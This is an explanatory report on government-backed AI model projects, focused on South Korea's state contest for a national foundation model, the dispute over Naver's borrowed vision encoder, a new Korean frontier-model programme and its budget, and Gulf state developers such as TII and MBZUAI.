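# State-backed newcomers in frontier AI and the language of a technology race

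## Which governments build AI models, and what they are trying to reach

State-backed AI models are large AI systems built by developers that a government owns, funds, supplies with chips or selects for a national project. Many governments outside the United States and China began sponsoring them in 2023, after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. South Korea, Japan, India, Singapore, Switzerland and several Gulf states now have at least one each. Officials mostly call the effort "sovereign AI", and ministers, vendors and newspapers often describe it as a race between nations. The models range from modest systems for languages that American products handle badly to attempts to match the world's best.

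### How a developer makes a foundation model

These projects mostly produce foundation models. Developers can adapt these large models, which are trained on broad data, to many tasks. Each one is a neural network, which passes data through layers of simple processing units. Every connection between two units has a strength, called a weight or parameter. These weights are numbers, often billions of them, that store what the model has learned.

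The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023, divides building an AI model into stages. Developers first collect text, images and other material, and remove duplicates and harmful content. In pretraining, an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors on billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. In post-training, developers show the model good answers to imitate, or reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. This stage needs much less computing power than pretraining but more human labour, and since early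 2025 a growing share of the improvement in leading models has come from it. Finally, the developer builds a product around the model and releases it.

The South Korean phone company SK Telecom pretrained its model A.X K1 on about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words), according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an inventory by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The run took about 73 days and used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia GPUs, a small fraction of the fleets that Bengio and colleagues describe.

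SK Telecom trained A.X K1 from scratch, starting with randomly set parameters. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system this way at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most governments with a model project have chosen the cheaper route of taking an existing model as a base model and training it further on local material.

At release, the developer also decides who gets the weights. It can keep them on its own servers and sell access over the internet, or publish them so that others can run and modify the model on their own machines. A model whose weights are published is called open-weight. People often call such models open source, but *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, points out that the developers of most of them do not fully disclose the training data and process. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) found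 that 43 out of 50 state-backed projects had published their weights in some form or had promised to.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into a single capability index, and the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. About 8 points separate OpenAI's GPT-5 from its successor, GPT-5.5. The best open-weight models have also trailed the best closed ones by an average of about 8 points since January 2026, a lag that Epoch AI puts at four months. If the trend holds, a ministry that orders a model equal to today's best and receives it a year later will own a model well behind the frontier.

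### What counts as sovereign, and who counts as state-backed

Sovereign AI is a government's effort to control some of the chips, data or models on which its country's AI depends. Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions and concludes that almost no country can control every layer. The term has no settled definition, as the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) acknowledges, and it is easily confused with several related terms. In *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), data sovereignty concerns jurisdiction over personal and government data, cloud sovereignty concerns where servers are located and who has access to them, and digital sovereignty covers a state's control over information systems at large.

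CNAS needed a rule strict enough to count with. Under CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), the method paper behind the inventory, a project has to satisfy three conditions:

- The government has committed itself in a document (a law, an official strategy that names the project, a contract, a grant) and has also contributed something material. Money qualifies, and so do a stake held by a sovereign wealth fund, land, tax credits, computing time, and operation by a publicly funded institution.
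- The project has the explicit aim of treating domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset, for the sake of national security, the economy, or the country's culture and language.
- A non-trivial public contribution goes into infrastructure, a model or a dataset. Where the budget is public, the floor is $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data.

Where no budget is public, CNAS staff look for a documented route for state resources to reach the project, then judge its scale from the hardware or the size of the model. CNAS admits that this leaves room for judgement. The minimum thresholds are deliberately low so that CNAS does not mistake a poor country for an unambitious one. A project can therefore qualify with a budget about a thousandth of what a leading model costs. The index excludes the United States and China, as well as partnerships that exist only in a press release.

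CNAS excludes contracts that mainly buy ready-made access to AI, even if the vendor tunes the product for the office that uses it. For example, Australia has a 12-month agreement with OpenAI for AI services, but this does not make OpenAI an Australian national project. The agreement is one of the few such purchases that Lu and colleagues could find on the public record. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) uses the term "outsourced provision" for governments that partner with firms to get AI tools to the public.

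Mistral, the French developer, is harder to classify. In November 2025 France and Germany announced a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to bring AI into public administration, with the systems in European data centres and a board of European nationals in charge of oversight. Lu and colleagues understandably list it in one place as an example of governments building models and in another as a hybrid of building and buying. Mistral belongs among the state-backed entrants because two governments chose it by name for a project they describe as sovereign, which is more than a purchase, though its case is weaker than that of a developer whose training runs the state pays for.

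A university consortium can qualify without a company's involvement. CNAS, for example, lists Switzerland's Apertus, a model from the country's public research institutions, as a sovereign model project. An ordinary research grant would not have been enough, because CNAS requires the money to build national capability, such as dedicated computing power or a publicly available model. But operation by a government-funded institution also counts as a material contribution, so a consortium of public universities may not need its own line in a ministry's budget. Lu and colleagues also treat such bodies as part of "government", including the research programme AI Singapore and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models.

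Loose use of "state-backed" does the most damage when it covers firms that merely receive subsidised chips. India's government combines public investment in computing with models from private companies, in a programme that *Sovereign AI* (2025) values at about $1.14 billion. Under CNAS's rule, a scheme that gives domestic users computing time is itself a sovereign AI project. A start-up that rents cheap hours from it on the same terms as everyone else is only a user of that project, and calling every such start-up state-backed would make the term nearly useless. A developer does count as state-backed when a government allots it chips to build a particular national model. Sarvam AI, an Indian company whose models cover the country's major languages, meets this test, and CNAS tracks its model as a project. The test is the purpose of the support, which can take forms other than chips. SK Telecom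 bought its own GPUs for A.X K1, but it also counts because it took state grants and trained the model under a government programme.

### How many projects, and how much money

By this rule CNAS counted 185 projects in its data to June 2026. Infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers made up 59 percent, models 32 percent and datasets 9 percent. Twenty-one of the model projects trained a model from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), a companion CNAS essay by the same researchers, puts from-scratch models at about 40 percent of all model projects, but 21 of the roughly 63 in the index is a third. The two figures probably use different denominators, because many projects do not disclose how they built their model.

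The index grew quickly, from a single entry for January 2023 to projects covering 67 countries and the European Union by mid-2026. But two in five of those countries back only one project, and ten countries account for nearly 40 percent of all projects, led by India with 11. The World Economic Forum finds that over 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, and only a handful have put dedicated computing investment behind it. CNAS's low minimum spending thresholds probably explain much of the gap between that handful and the index's 67 countries.

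Disclosed investment is even more concentrated. CNAS attributes more than 80 percent of it to the Middle East and East Asia, and nearly two-thirds to the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone. Outside the ten largest spenders, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. The CNAS totals combine announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the underlying documents do not reliably distinguish them. They also cover data centres as well as models. A government's place in the table therefore gives little idea of how much its model developers have received.

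Even the largest of these budgets pays for a small part of the world's computing power. CNAS puts 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States and China, citing an Epoch AI estimate of GPU clusters as of May 2025 that gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15 percent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate based on customs records, in which 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, or 82 percent together. Measured by ownership instead of location, Chinese companies held just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The American share is dominant on every count, and countries other than the United States and China together host between a tenth and a fifth of the total.

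### What the governments want

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University sorts governments' reasons for spending public money on AI models into three groups. The first, national interest, covers military security and prosperity, including protecting domestic industries and jobs. The second, technological sovereignty, means control over sensitive data and critical infrastructure, and less reliance on foreign technology. The third, soft power, means influence through technical standards and culture.

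CSET applies the scheme to five countries. It lists the main motive as national interest for the United States and China, technological sovereignty for France, soft power for Singapore, and all three for India. The Singaporean case suggests that "soft power" is too broad a category. Singapore's best-known models, the SEA-LION family, exist because global products cover Burmese, Khmer, Lao and other Southeast Asian languages poorly. That could equally be described as influence over the region, a defence against others' influence, or a public service. CNAS's criteria are clearer because they treat preserving culture and language as a separate interest.

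A government's motive for building a model determines what counts as success. A government that wants control can be content with a model far from the frontier. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents. Apertus performs below the frontier in general, but CNAS reports that it does this job better than Llama Scout, a model from the American company Meta. A government that wants prestige or a large share of the world market has a harder target. Chavez, a co-author of the CNAS index, names Japan, India, Germany and South Korea as countries with from-scratch projects aimed at the frontier. CNAS judges that none has reached it and that every from-scratch model in the index is far behind. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, more than 40 times as many. Size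 is only a rough guide to ability, but a gap that large probably reflects a real difference in ability.

Much of the public language about these projects assumes that they are pursuing the harder target and competing to reach it first. A race is a contest in which rivals seek the same prize and whoever arrives first gets it. Race framing means describing AI development as such a contest between nations, whether or not it is one. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), for example, states, "This is fundamentally a two-country race." Catching up means narrowing the distance to the leader, which doesn't require arriving first. South Korea's government wants the country to be among the top three AI powers, and it could achieve that years after another country does.

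## When a model counts as a nation's own: South Korea's state contest

South Korea is trying to reach the top three through a contest. In June 2025 its government announced the Independent AI Foundation Model project, which is run by the Ministry of Science and ICT and called Dokpamo for short in Korean. Each entry is a consortium led by a company. The state lends the consortia chips, pays for data and helps them hire researchers. About every six months it drops the weakest entry and gives the freed resources to the rest. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the goal was a model with about 95 percent of the performance of the world's top systems, a target that rises as those systems improve.

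Fifteen consortia applied. Ten passed a document review and five won places in August 2025, according to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. The five were SK Telecom, LG AI Research (the LG conglomerate's laboratory), Naver Cloud (part of the search company Naver), NC AI (an offshoot of a games company) and the start-up Upstage.

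For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs from SK Telecom and Naver and lent them to the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly on books, news articles and broadcasts for all the teams to share, though each team also received about $2 million to buy its own data. The government also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from overseas, but only Upstage took it. Kan and colleagues put the government's total budget for the contest at about $350 million. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing one leading system costs a similar amount, but the government had to spread its budget over several teams and more than two years.

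The contest was scheduled to narrow from five teams to four, then three, then two. The ministry would choose the two winners at the end of 2026 and give each of them 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027.

Each evaluation is out of 100 points: 40 for benchmarks (standardised tests of a model), 35 from outside experts and 25 from users. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* describes how the ministry applied this scheme in January 2026. The benchmarks included 13 widely used international tests and a set from the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body, on subjects such as mathematics, long texts and safety. Each team also took tests suited to its own objective, and Upstage and LG both got full marks on theirs. Ten specialists read the technical reports and training logs, and 49 professional users tried out web services that ran on the models.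 LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7. Under the schedule, only NC AI, which came last, should have left, but the ministry also removed Naver Cloud.

### Naver and the borrowed encoder

Naver had passed the benchmark stage. Its entry, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, was the only one of the five that could process images, video and sound as well as text. A language model works on lists of numbers that stand for tokens, so it relies on a vision encoder to convert photographs. The encoder is a smaller neural network that typically cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which the language model can process alongside the words of a question. The encoder's weights hold what it has learned about edges, faces or lettering. Naver took a trained vision encoder, weights included, from Qwen, a family of open-weight models by the Chinese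 company Alibaba. It also borrowed an encoder for sound.

The dispute began when critics claimed that the weights of the two encoders were suspiciously alike. Their main measure was cosine similarity. To compute it, one writes out the corresponding weights of two models as two long lists of numbers, a and b. Each list defines a direction in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and the cosine of the angle between the two directions is

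cos θ = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if one list is a copy of the other. It is usually close to 0 for two long, unrelated lists whose entries scatter around zero. Two networks that begin training from different random numbers should therefore score low on most layers even if they share a design, and a score near 1 points to copied weights.

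Cosine similarity can mislead. The lists (1, 1.1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 because all their entries are near 1, although they vary in exactly opposite ways. The Pearson correlation, which Naver's critics also cited, subtracts each list's average first and gives −1 for the same pair. Upstage faced a similar accusation of copying a Chinese model that winter. Its chief executive held a public verification, which showed that the accusers had misinterpreted their statistics, and they apologised. Naver's own technical report mentioned the encoders, so nobody had to rely on statistics in that case.

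Naver defended its use of Alibaba's encoder in The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*. The company argued that the encoder was a tool that plugged into the foundation model, and that it had chosen a standard, high-performing module to make the whole product more stable. Naver said it already had the technology to switch to its own encoder. It compared the language model to the brain and the encoder to only the optic nerve. Critics replied that the encoder also picks out which visual information matters, which is partly the brain's work. Industry sources said the encoder accounted for about 12 percent of the model's parameters.

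The critics have the stronger argument about the analogy. If an encoder discards a detail, the language model can't recover it, so Alibaba's training limited the visual information available to Naver's model. But this doesn't refute the claim that Naver could replace the encoder. A language model learns to use the output of one particular encoder, so replacing it would have required some retraining, though probably far less than pretraining the whole model again.

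The call for applications had required that models be developed domestically from design to pretraining and have no licensing problems with other developers' models. In early January a ministry official said the ministry had set no specific criteria for "from scratch" and that no global standard existed. On 15 January Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, announced that Naver had failed to meet the requirement. The ministry now said resetting the weights before training was a basic condition that industry and academia broadly accept.

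The ministry explained its judgement using technical, policy and ethical tests. The technical test requires a team to train the model from end to end, with its own architecture, data and learning process, even if it uses open-source tools. The policy and ethical tests require sovereign control free of outside licensing constraints, openness about what the team has used, and compliance with open-source licences. The licences of Naver's encoders posed no problem, but Naver failed because it had used the encoders' weights unchanged. The ministry wanted proof that a team had reset the weights and retrained on data it had secured itself.

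According to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), Ryu said that as far as he knew Naver had never asked beforehand whether the encoders were allowed, and that its written explanation came too late to count. Naver accepted the decision. The wording of the call supports the ministry, since Alibaba had pretrained the encoder, but the timing does not. Kan and colleagues report that the ministry decided only after the teams had submitted their models that foreign architectures were acceptable and that even auxiliary components needed fresh weights.

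### Three meanings of "own"

The ministry counted a model as Korean only if a Korean team had trained all of it. Lee Seong-yeob, who teaches technology management at Korea University, defended this standard in Digital Today, arguing that a model meant for core national infrastructure must not carry a risk of technological dependence. Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told the same outlet that he saw no need to insist on training from scratch as long as Koreans have the rights to modify a model and operate it independently. Naver's defence relies on a third definition, under which a model with borrowed parts still counts as Korean if the developer could replace them.

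| What the developer borrows | "Own" means trained at home | "Own" means free to run and change | "Own" means replaceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published architecture | Allowed in practice | Own | Own |
| Open-source code | Own | Own, if the licence permits | Own |
| Trained weights under an open licence | Not own | Own | Own only if a substitute exists |
| Nvidia chips | Outside the test | Own, once the chips are in the country | Not own |

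An architecture is a network's design, such as how many layers it has and how they connect, and researchers publish many of them. The ministry's technical test refers to self-developed architectures, but in practice the ministry accepted foreign ones. This is sensible even if origin is what matters, because neither a borrowed architecture nor open-source training code contains anything learned from training.

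The definitions conflict over weights. By Lee Kyung-jeon's standard, Naver's encoder was acceptable as long as the licence held, and some Koreans worried that Alibaba might change the licence. Common permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 cannot be revoked for a version already released, so a developer who relies on one can normally keep using that version but has no claim on the next. By Naver's own standard, the encoder is acceptable only if the company's in-house substitute works about as well. Naver had not submitted a model that would have shown this.

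The teams depend on Nvidia chips to train their models, and Kan and colleagues judge that the Korean chip designers Rebellions and FuriosaAI remain behind Nvidia in scale, software and availability. A Korean developer that lost access to Qwen could train another encoder, but without access to new Nvidia chips it would struggle to train its next model at all. The ministry's rule against borrowed weights therefore bars a small dependence but permits a much larger one, although a rule against foreign chips would probably have left the contest without entrants.

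The ministry's rule makes more sense as a test of skill than as a test of independence. A team that starts every component from random weights shows that it can build them all, and the contest exists to fund that ability. But the rule was a poor guide to Naver's skill, because Naver had pretrained language models before ChatGPT came out. Choi Byoung-ho of Korea University drew roughly this distinction at the time. He thought Naver's model was unlikely to qualify, and attributed that to strategy, since the company had not submitted a model that met the call's requirements.

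### The second evaluation

With two teams gone, the ministry invited anyone eligible to apply for the open place. Naver and NC AI declined to return, and the internet company Kakao, which had not made the original five, also declined. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) quotes a start-up official who thought the programme had become "a contest of mutual accusations". The official added that forming and running a large consortium was already a heavy burden for a small firm. The place went to Motif Technologies, a start-up of fewer than 30 people that had split off from the software company Moreh in February 2025.

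The ministry announced the second result on 18 August 2026. It kept the division into 40, 35 and 25 points but changed what went into them. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, now supplied 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and NIA tests in seven fields supplied the other 15. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) reports that ten outside experts (five academics, three people from industry and two from research institutes) gave up to 10 points for strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for the model's wider effects. They also checked each model against a minimum standard of originality. Of the 25 user points, 15 came from the heads of 49 AI start-ups and 10 from members of the public. The ministry drew 200 members of the public at random within quotas for age and sex, and 185 took part.

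The four teams averaged 22.5 points on benchmarks, 28.8 from the experts and 17.6 from users. At first the ministry named only the three survivors. Two days later it added the best score in each category, and on 27 August, after Motif asked for full disclosure and the other teams agreed, it published everything. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, give the scores:

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
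|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif was eliminated despite having the best benchmark result. Ryu said that its model had done less well on usability and applicability, and that these carried substantial weight within 75 of the points, presumably all those outside the Artificial Analysis index. The Korea Times lists what the ministry admired in the survivors: LG's reliability and risk management, SK Telecom's large commercial deployments, and Upstage's link with the web portal Daum and work with FuriosaAI on Korean chips. Most of these are easier for an established company to offer than for an eighteen-month-old start-up.

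User marks decided which team left the contest. On benchmarks and expert marks alone, LG would have left with 50.1 points, behind Upstage with 51.8, Motif with 51.7 and SK Telecom with 51.5. The scoring also shrank Motif's lead. Motif 3 scored 47 on the index, about ten points more than Upstage's model, and in Kan and colleagues' experience a gap that size almost always marks a step change in ability. The ministry seems to have converted index scores to contest points in proportion, since 47 on the index became 11.9 out of 25. At that rate, ten index points were worth about two and a half contest points, half the gap between the best and worst teams on user marks.

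A usability test is reasonable, because developers can tune a model to do well on known benchmarks and a model that people dislike using will not spread through Korean industry. Even Kan and colleagues allow that Motif's model might have been tuned this way, but they object to how the ministry ran the test. The judges knew which company had made which model, so familiar names may have had an advantage, and nobody outside the contest knows what tasks the users set. The expert categories were also vague. Kan and colleagues also heard that reviewers feared Motif's technology might pass abroad through foreign investors, which is an odd worry because the contest obliges teams to publish their technical components. The ministry answers that it worked out the criteria with the teams over several meetings and that no team objected to the final version. This makes it hard to call the elimination irregular,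 but it doesn't show that a panel of 49 people who could see the names was a good way to find the best developer.

### Objections to choosing by elimination

Kan and colleagues think the cut may force Motif to leave Korea to find capital and chips. They estimate that all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, would cost about $15 million at current prices, so the state was withdrawing support from the team that had achieved the most with the fewest resources. By most accounts, Naver and Motif, two of the three teams the ministry has removed, could build good models. Eliminating a strong developer over one component or an unfamiliar name can lose the country more ability than the contest builds.

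Critics in the industry also thought the format was too slow. They argued that it divides chips among several teams in the early rounds, when none has enough, and that by the time it concentrates them on two winners, frontier models have advanced.

Ryu conceded part of this in October 2026. He said the contest had "created a stigma for companies that were eliminated," and that the ministry had foreseen the risk but had too few resources to avoid it. He defended the contest by saying that a year earlier Korea had been badly short of GPUs and few of its companies were trying to build their own models. He argued that the competition had changed that and had helped a Korean model reach third place in a world ranking. On a later version of the same index, Korean models scored between 8 and 14 in early December, according to ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*. The ministry has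 also said that the project's purpose is not to rank teams and that it wants Korean AI companies as a whole to grow.

Pressure from the contest seems to have pushed the teams to improve their models. LG AI Research, which had the lowest benchmark scores in August, opened an improved model, K-EXAONE 2.5, to free public use in November. *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026) reports LG's claim that combined performance on 24 measures had risen by more than 70 percent in eight weeks. LG took the measurements itself and compared the model with a light version of China's DeepSeek rather than DeepSeek's best. It also cut the supported languages from ten to two, which may have been a sensible way to focus or a short-term choice made because the next test was three months away.

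Each of the three remaining teams has about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs in the second half of 2026, up from 768 in the first half. The choice of the final two has moved from the end of 2026 to February 2027.

### A second programme for the frontier

By the time Ryu announced the August result, the ministry had begun to doubt that the contest could reach its target. In July, Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, had said he planned to put more than 3.5 trillion won into a frontier-class model. The government's September budget proposal raised this to 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), ten times the contest's planned cost. Most of it, 3.85 trillion won, was for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs. Another 800 billion won would pay for about a trillion tokens of high-quality training data, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026).

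The state would also fund the programme differently from the contest, where it lends chips and gives grants. It would buy equity, so that the public shares in any returns, and the companies would have to bring matching private money. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes one option, a special purpose company set up solely for this project, with several of the country's leading developers taking part. Bae told parliament that the intended scale is 300 billion to a trillion parameters for the contest's models and two trillion to about ten trillion for the frontier programme's.

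Officials attribute the change to Claude Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic previewed in April 2026. Ryu said that models had improved so fast since then that the gap had widened, and the ministry had to ask whether the 95 percent target still made sense. In May and June it consulted about ten experts from major AI companies, who reportedly agreed that the country needed investment on an entirely different scale and should pool its resources in one effort. Bae also wants a frontier model to help defend Korea against cyberattacks, and he calls such a model a strategic asset that the country must have. 이 (2026) reports in *종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보"* that Bae admitted under questioning that Korea has no access to Mythos.

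Mythos explains why the ministry is in a hurry better than it explains what the ministry is aiming for. Ryu told reporters that competing on equal terms with American companies was unrealistic, but that state money and matching private investment could produce a model close to the best Chinese open models. *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026) prints his answers in full. Three weeks later Bae promised parliament a model good enough to cope with Mythos, but warned that resources alone would not produce one. Building a model slightly below the Chinese leaders is a different goal from building one that can hold off attacks by the strongest American system, and the ministry has not reconciled the two.

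Critics accuse the government of paying for the same thing twice. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University pointed out that the contest's original purpose was also to approach the frontier. He advised the government to state what the new programme is meant to achieve and to avoid buying datasets and other resources twice. Lee Seong-yeob, who had defended the ministry over Naver, now doubted that the contest was worth continuing. He said that if the frontier programme succeeds, companies and public offices will use its model and ignore the contest's winners. Kim Sun-min, a member of parliament from the small Rebuilding Korea Party, complained that the ministry called the two projects separate but had submitted a plan that combined them.

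The ministry says the contest will turn towards models for particular industries and public services, while the frontier programme will deal with national security and other large problems. The contest's two winners may join the frontier programme or stay with industrial models. Ryu has said that other firms, including start-ups, must also have a fair chance at the frontier programme's money.

Bae's account of the planning shows that this division of labour came late. He told a parliamentary committee that the ministry first meant to give the frontier work to the contest's two winners (이, 2026, *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다"*). It dropped the idea because a jump from 1,000 GPUs to more than 10,000 would have looked like favouritism, and chose an open call and state equity instead. At the same hearing he said he did not consider the two projects separate. The ministry has thus answered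 complaints of duplication by stressing how the projects differ, and complaints that the new programme came from nowhere by stressing how they are connected. Both descriptions may be fair, but each makes the other less convincing.

Park Jeong-ha of the opposition People Power Party asked whether 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion won of private money would create a 16-trillion-won company as a privilege for a favoured few. He also demanded records of who had decided on it. Bae replied that he had proposed the programme himself and that some meetings had no finished minutes.

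In early November Park's party put the 4.7 trillion won on a list of items it wanted to cut deeply. The government had already moved the programme out of its general account and into the new Future Fund, which holds surplus tax revenue from the semiconductor boom. Segye Ilbo's *‘미래기금 여유자금’ 104조 놓고 “빚투” “재정안정화”* reports Park's objection that this would put the company beyond parliament's control. The fund became the main obstacle in the budget talks. On 2 December 2026 the National Assembly passed a budget of 825 trillion won by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* (조, 2026) reports that the parties had cut the fund's project spending from 45.4 to 39 trillion won. They had also reduced the share that the government may alter without parliamentary approval from 30 to 20 percent.

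The frontier programme probably kept almost all of its proposed funding. The science ministry received 29.7 trillion won, slightly more than the government had requested, and The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) lists 4.6 trillion won of it for GPUs, data and talent. The September proposal included 4.65 trillion won for the programme's GPUs and data. But the 4.6 trillion won item does not name the programme, and the ministry's published budget summary was only about two pages long, according to SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대*. The ministry had planned to open applications as soon as the budget passed and to start the programme in March 2027. In late October it had still not decided whether to set up a company for the work, or how much of that company the public would own.

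## How other governments pay for and organise their models

Governments outside South Korea have taken different approaches to public ownership of AI developers. Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia own their developers outright. India and Japan mostly leave developers privately owned and help pay for their chips. Switzerland assigned model development to two public universities and a public supercomputing centre. France supports a private company, Mistral, mainly by buying from it and promoting it, while Britain buys small stakes in start-ups.

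Ownership affects the supply chain less than one might expect. CNAS finds that more than three-fifths of the projects in its index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 percent since April 2026, though this could partly reflect projects disclosing less about their suppliers. The arrangements differ more in who decides how large a model to train, whether to publish it and whether to make another.

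### State developers in the Gulf

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon models, is part of the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council. The emirate pays for TII's staff and computing, and TII has no outside shareholders. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) covers the first generation of models, the largest of which had 180 billion parameters. TII trained that model on up to 4,096 Nvidia GPUs rented from Amazon's cloud service.

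A developer that doesn't depend on sales can change its licences easily. TII has done so repeatedly, so a firm that built a product on one Falcon model could not be sure of the terms for the next. When TII released Falcon 40B in May 2023, it asked successful commercial users for a share of their revenue. Within about a week it switched to Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and change the weights for free. Falcon 180B had a stricter licence that limited other companies' freedom to sell access to the model. For Falcon 2, TII wrote a licence based on Apache 2.0 but added an acceptable use policy, according to the *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024).

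Falcon 40B and Falcon 180B each led the table of open models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, when they came out. TII then stopped competing on size. Falcon 2 had 11 billion parameters, and the largest model in the Falcon-H1 family of May 2025 has 34 billion. Every block of Falcon-H1 runs two ways of handling text side by side. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long documents, while a state-space layer keeps a running summary of fixed size. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) contrasts this parallel design with a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which alternates between different kinds of layer. The smallest Falcon-H1 has 521 million parameters, few enough for the researchers to test 84 configurations of it on a single GPU.

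Abu Dhabi could probably afford a much larger Falcon model. CNAS lists a $3.54 billion cloud project there, which the American company Oracle operates for a government department using more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. That money mainly buys AI services for public offices and regulated industries. A rich state with its own AI developer may still decide that using AI matters more than training the largest model.

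Abu Dhabi also funds the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), whose K2 models have no connection with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The university released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model for mathematical reasoning, in September 2025. *K2-Think* (2025) reports that the model matched or beat much larger ones, including DeepSeek V3.1, on difficult mathematics. The university built K2 Think by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so it would have failed the South Korean ministry's test of originality. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon challenged the results. They found test problems in the training data, and objected that K2 Think could choose the best of several answers while the other models had only one attempt.

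The university then built its own base model. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model that the university pretrained itself and then trained in four further stages before post-training. After pretraining alone, K2-V2 solved none of the problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. It solved 53 percent after the third further stage and 47 percent after the fourth. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed, ending at 75.2 against 86.1 for Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The comparison favours K2-V2 in mathematics, because the rivals were older base models with little training in long reasoning. K2-V2's weaker knowledge is probably a result of the university no longer building on Alibaba's models. K2 Think V2, released in January 2026, builds on K2-V2.

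Saudi Arabia gathered much of its AI work into one company, Humain, in May 2025. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns the company, whose business ranges from data centres with Nvidia chips to consumer apps. The state's data and AI authority started Humain's Arabic model, ALLaM, before the company existed. It trained some versions from Meta's Llama 2 and others from scratch, and published a 7-billion-parameter version under the Apache 2.0 licence. Humain introduced a 34-billion-parameter version through its chat app in August 2025. A state company with a business to build has more reason than a research institute to sell access to its best model instead of giving it away.

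State ownership makes decisions fast, but it doesn't guarantee that a project stays at the same institution. ALLaM moved to a different institution within about two years, without any change of government. TII went from releasing one of the world's largest open models to releasing some of the smallest in less than two years.

### Subsidised chips in India and Japan

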